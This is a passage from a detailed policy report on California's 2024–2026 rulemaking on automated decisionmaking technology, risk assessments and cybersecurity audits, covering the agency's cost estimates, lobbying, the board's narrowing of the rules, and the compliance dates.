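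They called the first year "by far the most adverse". But in the yearly figures that Genest and Williams quoted from the assessment, job losses peak at 126,000 in 2030 and state revenue losses at $2.8 billion in 2028. By 2036 both become gains, with state revenue up $4.3 billion. Genest and Williams put the job gain at 241,000, while the California Privacy Protection Agency later said its original estimate was 233,000.

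The large gains at the end of the decade depend on the cybercrime savings, and much of the projected increase in jobs and output would disappear if the economists corrected the growth rates. The early losses are also uncertain, because the model projects a drop in state output almost eight times the direct cost of $3.5 billion. The estimate of 98,000 lost jobs, which could be quoted against the regulations, comes from the same model as the later gains.

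### The alternatives and the Department of Finance

State guidelines call for comparing proposed rules with at least one weaker and one stricter alternative. The weaker alternative would have required fewer audits and removed behavioral advertising from the ADMT and risk assessment rules. Averaged across three ways of reducing the number of audits, it would have cost 31% less than the proposed rules in the first year. The stricter alternative would have required an audit of every business under the CCPA and more work on ADMT and risk assessments, at a cost of $6.4 billion.

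Removing behavioral advertising from the rules, the change Le asked about in November, would have saved only about $170 million in the first year. To make this estimate, the economists checked 100 company websites, but they found no advertisements on any of them and acknowledged that the sample was probably too small to measure how many businesses used targeted ads. They assumed that the change would exempt 20% of businesses from the ADMT rules and 2% from the risk assessment rules.

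The agency rejected the weaker package as less effective at protecting privacy and the stricter one as too costly.

The Department of Finance took part in the assessment from the start. It supplied the forecasts for the baseline, and its chief economist and her staff commented on the work as the economists prepared it. The department's budget manager signed the California Privacy Protection Agency's final *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement* on 4 September 2025. The signature covered the effects on government budgets, not the estimates of business costs or cybercrime.

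The agency expected its own costs to be small: $44,625 to build web forms and $129,035 a year to handle filings and complaints. The yearly amount included half of one analyst's time to process certifications for about 52,000 risk assessments and 25,000 audits. That allows about 45 seconds per certification, even if the analyst reads none of the abridged assessments, so Mactaggart's doubt that the agency could review them all was reasonable.

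### The estimates after the rules were narrowed

The board narrowed the rules in May 2025 and adopted them in July. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Privacy Regulator Finalizes Automated Decisionmaking, Cybersecurity, and Risk Assessment Regulations* (2025) reports that the agency made no changes after the second round of comments, so the May revisions account for the lower cost estimates. The first-year estimate fell by about $2.25 billion, or 64%, and the ten-year estimate fell from $9.725 billion to $4.835 billion.

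The agency explained what it had changed in the calculation. Applying those changes to the 2024 figures gives roughly these first-year savings:

- $690 million from the narrower ADMT rules, which the agency now expected to cover 5,233 businesses, or 10% of the total.
- $530 million from assuming that every business already used a security framework, so that all of them got the 30% discount on audits.
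- $380 million from simpler audits, which the agency thought would take 25% fewer hours.
- $540 million from phasing in the audits, with the largest businesses going first.
- Less than $80 million from lighter risk assessments and from dropping some of the updates to existing rules.

Almost half of the first-year saving therefore came from changes that did not reduce the work the rules required. The security framework discount was a new assumption about what businesses were already doing, and the phase-in moved costs into later years.

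The ten-year figures are a better guide to what changed. Each figure in the 2024 column below is the first-year cost plus nine more years of costs at the midpoint of the economists' range.

| Part of the package | Ten-year cost, 2024 draft | Ten-year cost, final rules |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity audits | $6.2 billion | $3.44 billion |
| ADMT | $2.5 billion | $0.45 billion |
| Risk assessments | $0.62 billion | $0.62 billion |
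| Updates to existing rules | $0.37 billion | $0.33 billion |
| Total | $9.7 billion | $4.83 billion |

The estimated cost of the ADMT rules fell by more than 80%. The estimated cost of risk assessments hardly changed, even though the agency had estimated that 2% fewer businesses would need one and that each would take 10% less time.

The agency also raised its estimate of the benefits over ten years from $186 billion to $282 billion, even though it had weakened the rules. It expected only $1.0 billion in the first year because of the phase-in, but $111 billion in the tenth. The estimate appears to have risen mainly because the ten years now ran from 2028 to 2037 instead of from 2027 to 2036. One more year of growth at the disputed rates is enough to raise the final year's benefits from $66 billion to about $110 billion, so the agency had evidently not adopted Genest and Williams's correction.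 The new assumption about security frameworks also strengthened their other objection, because if every business already followed one, it is harder to see why audits would prevent so much crime.

The projected effects on employment also changed, to 92,000 fewer jobs in 2028 and 358,000 more in 2037. The California Privacy Protection Agency's final form makes a misleading comparison between the adopted rules and the weaker alternative, because the agency had updated the estimates for its own rules but apparently left the alternative at its 2024 values. The form lists costs of $4.8 billion for the adopted rules and $7.8 billion for the alternative, with the adopted rules bringing more than four times the benefits.

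## The public comments and how the rules changed

The comment period that opened on 22 November 2024 was due to end on 14 January 2025. After the Los Angeles wildfires that January, the California Privacy Protection Agency moved the deadline to 19 February, giving the public 89 days instead of the required 45. It kept the hearing planned for 14 January and added a second on the new closing date, both in person and on Zoom, according to the agency's *Public Comment Session* (2025).

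WSGR Data Advisor's *CPPA Board Grapples with Public Concerns* (2025) reported that the agency received 630 comments filling 1,664 pages. Those totals are a poor guide to public opinion because some supporters sent form letters. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Public Comment on CCPA Updates, Cyber, Risk, ADMT, and Insurance Regulations* (2025) includes one from 7 January asking for protection from "discrimination and data scraping", and another sender used the same words a day later. According to LAist's *California regulator weakens AI rules*, Soltani said that businesses and their trade groups wrote 90% of the comments in the earlier, informal rounds, before the agency's 2024 listening sessions.

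### The argument over authority

The California Chamber of Commerce set out its legal case in *CCPA Rulemaking*, a letter dated 18 February 2025. It read the mandate for rules on ADMT "access and opt-out rights" as requiring the agency to explain how the CCPA's existing opt-outs, such as the opt-out from the sale of data, apply when a business uses ADMT. On that reading, the agency had invented a new right to opt out of ADMT itself.

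The Chamber also argued that a decision is not automated if a human can overturn it, so the rules could not cover tools that merely help someone decide. It said the rules could not cover training a model either, because that does not involve a decision about a particular person. Proposition 24 never mentions artificial intelligence, and the Chamber wanted every reference to AI deleted from the rules. In its footnotes, the Chamber cited Mactaggart's remarks from the November meeting as evidence of what the law's drafters had intended.

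The Chamber was right that the statute doesn't mention AI, but its reading of the opt-out is hard to accept. Under that reading, the mandate would have added very little, because the existing opt-outs already applied whatever technology a business used. The Chamber's test for "automated" would also have exempted almost everything, because somebody in a company can nearly always overturn a decision, even if nobody ever reviews it.

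The Chamber's other main objection in the letter was that five unelected board members were adopting policies that elected representatives had abandoned. In 2024, legislators had considered and dropped several bills on the same subjects, including AB 2930, which would have required impact assessments for automated tools used in consequential decisions.

Supporters of the rules answered this in an open letter of 15 April, published by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025). Twenty-eight organizations signed it, including the ACLU's California lobbying arm, the state labor federation, the nurses' union and Gig Workers Rising. They warned that without strong rules, data-driven tools could lock people out of jobs, homes and healthcare. They also said that voters had given the agency its authority, and that many of the groups telling it to defer to the legislature were opposing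 bills on automated decisions there. The charge of inconsistency is fair, but it doesn't settle what Proposition 24 allows.

Some commenters cared more about clarifying the draft than shrinking it. In *FPF Submits Comments to the California Privacy Protection Agency on Proposed Rulemaking*, the Future of Privacy Forum asked the agency to concentrate on the riskiest uses and to clarify when a tool "substantially facilitates" a decision. The agency eventually deleted that phrase.

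### The legislators, the governor and the board

On the last day for comments, 18 members of the California Legislature (2025) wrote in *Public Comment on ADMT Regulations* that the board had no authority to regulate AI and should "redraft all of your regulations" to minimize their cost. They cited the agency's estimates of costs and lost jobs, warned of a possible $2 billion state deficit, and objected to Liebert's remarks in November about the legislature's capacity to handle AI policy. They told all five board members "you voted to move these regulations forward", although Mactaggart had voted no and Brandie Nonnecke was not yet on the board.

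A month later, Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Recruited to Fight Privacy Agency's AI Rule* (2025) reported that the Chamber had drafted the letter. Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin, the lead signer, confirmed this, while the Chamber declined to say whether it had played a role. The letter was therefore a second submission from the Chamber, though the signers may well have agreed with every word. Because it was on legislature letterhead, it looked like an independent objection from the branch of government whose powers the agency was supposedly usurping.

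The board had changed by then. Le, who had led the drafting of the ADMT rules, left in January. EPIC's open letter described him as "unceremoniously removed". Soltani had also left, and Tom Kemp succeeded him as executive director.

Before the board's meeting on 4 April, staff released a new draft with later deadlines but only minor substantive changes, according to Privacy World's *The Future for California's Latest Generation of Privacy Regulations Is Uncertain* (2025). The board told staff to narrow the draft. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Stall on Automated Decision-Making Technology Rules from the California Privacy Protection Agency* (2025) lists six subjects for revision: the definitions of ADMT and significant decision, the provisions on advertising, monitoring and training, and what businesses had to file about their risk assessments. Mactaggart worried at the meeting that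 industry lawsuits could overwhelm the agency's small staff with paperwork. In November he had dismissed the threat of lawsuits as a red herring, but he was referring to suits over rules that were too narrow.

Governor Gavin Newsom wrote to the board later in April. KQED's *Newsom Signals to California Privacy Watchdog That He's on Big Tech's Side* quotes him as saying that the agency could meet its obligations "without venturing into areas beyond its mandate". Newsom added that his office had been giving staff the same message for a year, beginning well before the November vote. Jake Snow of the ACLU of Northern California called it unfortunate to see industry talking points in a governor's letter. Kemp replied that the board was still refining the draft and would discuss it on 1 May.

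### What the board cut

On 1 May the board voted unanimously for a much narrower text, which later became final without further substantive changes.

| Subject | November 2024 draft | May 2025 text |
|---|---|---|
| ADMT | Technology that replaces human decision-making or is a key factor in it | Technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making |
| Artificial intelligence | Defined, and covered by the risk assessment rules | Not mentioned |
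| Significant decisions | Included insurance, criminal justice services and essential goods | Only finance, housing, education, work and healthcare |
| Behavioral advertising | Opt-out and risk assessment | Neither |
| Training | Opt-out; risk assessment if the technology was *capable* of certain uses | No opt-out; risk assessment if the business *intends* certain uses |
| Monitoring at work, at school and in public | Opt-out, with exceptions, and risk assessment | Risk assessment for some inferences about workers, students and applicants, or about visitors to sensitive locations |
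| Risk assessment filings | Abridged assessments every year; full ones within 10 business days of a request | Statistics and a sworn statement every year; full reports within 30 days of a request |
| First cybersecurity audit | Within 24 months | April 2028, 2029 or 2030, depending on revenue |

The California Privacy Protection Agency deleted the words "artificial intelligence" from the rules, but noted in its Final Statement of Reasons that the rules may still apply when AI processes personal information. The greater loss was in the training rules, which no longer specifically cover generative models or deepfakes.

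The revisions removed the proposed opt-out from ads that a company bases on its customers' activity on its own site. LAist reported that the rules no longer regulate behavioral advertising, but this slightly overstates the change. A business that sells or shares personal data for advertising still needs a risk assessment, and consumers can still opt out of the sale or sharing under the CCPA itself.

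Assigning work now counts as a significant decision only for employees, so a gig app can assign rides or deliveries to independent contractors without triggering the ADMT rules. The rules still cover decisions about whether to hire contractors and what to pay them.

### When a human is involved

The new definition has the largest effect. Technology "substantially replaces" human decision-making if a business uses its output to decide without human involvement. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, review it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

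The retail chain's software gave a job applicant a score of 41. If the recruiter sorts applications by score and never opens the low ones, no human is involved and the ADMT rules apply. The rules do not apply if the recruiter reads her whole application alongside the score and has the power to interview her anyway, even if the score is the main reason for rejecting her. The 2024 draft covered both cases.

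Critics told LAist that employers could escape the rules by claiming that a tool is only advisory. The rules make that harder, because a recruiter who approves whatever the software recommends does not count as human involvement. But each business judges for itself whether its recruiters are involved enough. If it wrongly decides that they are, the applicant gets no notice and probably never learns that she had any rights.

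Even where the rules apply, she has fewer rights than before. She can no longer make the chain keep her data out of training, and the chain can more easily use the hiring exception to refuse an opt-out. The exception now requires only that the software work for its purpose and not discriminate unlawfully, so the chain no longer has to need the software or have evaluated it beforehand. If she asks for access, the chain must explain the logic and the outcome, but it may withhold trade secrets and can choose whether to include the score.

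### A weaker risk assessment

The changes to risk assessments drew less attention but were substantial. The draft banned activities whose risks outweigh their benefits. The final text replaces that ban with a statement of the assessment's goal, taken from the statute. The agency says this makes the goal clear, but that explanation barely addresses the removal of the ban.

Businesses must still identify the benefits and harms of what they plan to do, but they no longer have to include them in the written report. The agency can demand that report, which still covers the purpose, the data and the safeguards. Testing ADMT for accuracy and discrimination is now one example of a safeguard that a business may consider. Nonnecke worried at the May meeting that companies could end up "writing the exam by which they're graded".

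Businesses can reuse an assessment prepared under another law if they add anything California requires that the other law does not. The rules give an example based on Colorado's law.

### What Mactaggart got

Mactaggart won most of what he had asked for in November, though the board kept both of the articles he had wanted to remove.

His proposal not to require an opt-out when a human is materially involved in a decision fared best, because the new definition excludes such decisions from the ADMT rules altogether.

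The board also dropped "access to" from the definition of a significant decision. He had wanted only denials to count, but the final text still covers decisions to provide or deny a service. He had also asked which goods and services were essential. The board deleted that category, so the rules no longer cover grocery delivery, his best example of overreach.

The rules let businesses reuse assessments from other jurisdictions, as he had asked, but don't include the list he wanted of the ones California would accept. The agency did not adopt his proposal to base risk assessments on the danger of an activity regardless of the technology, so using ADMT for a significant decision still triggers an assessment.

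### Why the agency narrowed the rules

The agency used the same phrase to explain dozens of the cuts, saying they would "simplify implementation for businesses at this time". It also said it was responding to comments and bringing the rules closer to other jurisdictions' laws, including the GDPR and Colorado's privacy law. It said it might revisit the definitions of "ADMT" and "significant decision" later.

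Consumer advocates thought the agency had given in. Kara Williams of EPIC told LAist that the drafts had become "weaker and weaker" as the tech industry applied pressure. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, asked what the point of the rules would be by the time they were published.

The order of events supports part of this criticism. Staff proposed only minor changes in early April, and the deep cuts came after the board asked for them that month. But the board made that request before Newsom's letter arrived, and several members had already called the draft too broad in November, so the rules would have been narrowed somewhat anyway. Political pressure more plausibly explains how far the board went, especially on the definition of ADMT, where it abandoned the "key factor" test when it could have clarified it.

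### Adoption and compliance dates

The agency took comments on the revised text from 9 May to 2 June. It received more than 575 pages from 70 commenters, according to National Law Review's *California Privacy Regulator Moves to Finalize Long-Awaited CCPA Regulations*. Labor and consumer groups called the text a significant retreat from protecting workers. In its *Comments on Revised Proposed Regulations* (2025), the Business Software Alliance, the software industry's main lobby, welcomed many of the changes but asked for more.

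Staff concluded that the text struck "an appropriate balance" and made no substantive changes. In November, Urban had correctly predicted that formal rulemaking would allow large revisions, and Daylami had correctly predicted that businesses would get only one real chance to obtain them.

The board adopted the rules 5–0 on 24 July 2025, with Mactaggart voting yes. The Office of Administrative Law approved them that September, ahead of the November deadline. The duties arrive in stages:

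- **1 January 2026:** The rules took effect. A business starting a new high-risk activity must assess it first, as Future of Privacy Forum's *CCPA Regulations Issue Brief* (2025) explains.
- **1 January 2027:** Businesses must comply with the ADMT rules.
- **31 December 2027:** Businesses must have assessed high-risk activities that were already under way when the rules took effect.
- **1 April 2028:** The first risk assessment filings are due, as are the first audit reports from businesses with revenue above $100 million.
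- **1 April 2029:** The first audit reports are due from businesses with revenue between $50 million and $100 million.
- **1 April 2030:** The first audit reports are due from smaller businesses that meet the audit criteria.

### The rules in December 2026

*A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), an opinion column IAPP published on 20 November, still gives 1 January 2027 as the start date for the new ADMT duties. From then on, a covered business that uses ADMT for a significant decision must give notice beforehand, answer requests for access, and offer either an opt-out or an appeal to a human unless an exception applies.

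Colorado's new law on automated decisions takes effect the same day, and it weakens one of the agency's reasons for narrowing its own rules. It covers technology that helps to "make, guide or assist" a decision if the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. That is closer to California's abandoned draft than to its final text. Colorado also covers insurance and has no exemption for small companies. California goes further by offering an opt-out, but for a business operating in both states, a tool with a human reviewer may be regulated only in Colorado.

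The California Privacy Protection Agency has meanwhile started to amend the package. Its *Meeting Notice & Agenda* (2026) for 5 and 6 November listed possible changes to the sections on audits, risk assessment filings, and the ADMT opt-out and access rights. Only Urban, Liebert and Mactaggart remain from the board that voted in November 2024.

On 4 December, CalPrivacy (2026) opened formal rulemaking on a proposal mainly about opt-out preference signals, browser settings that people use to tell every site they visit not to sell or share their data. It also includes technical revisions throughout the regulations. CalPrivacy did not mention a delay to the ADMT duties in its announcement. The public can comment until 20 January 2027, nearly three weeks after those duties begin.
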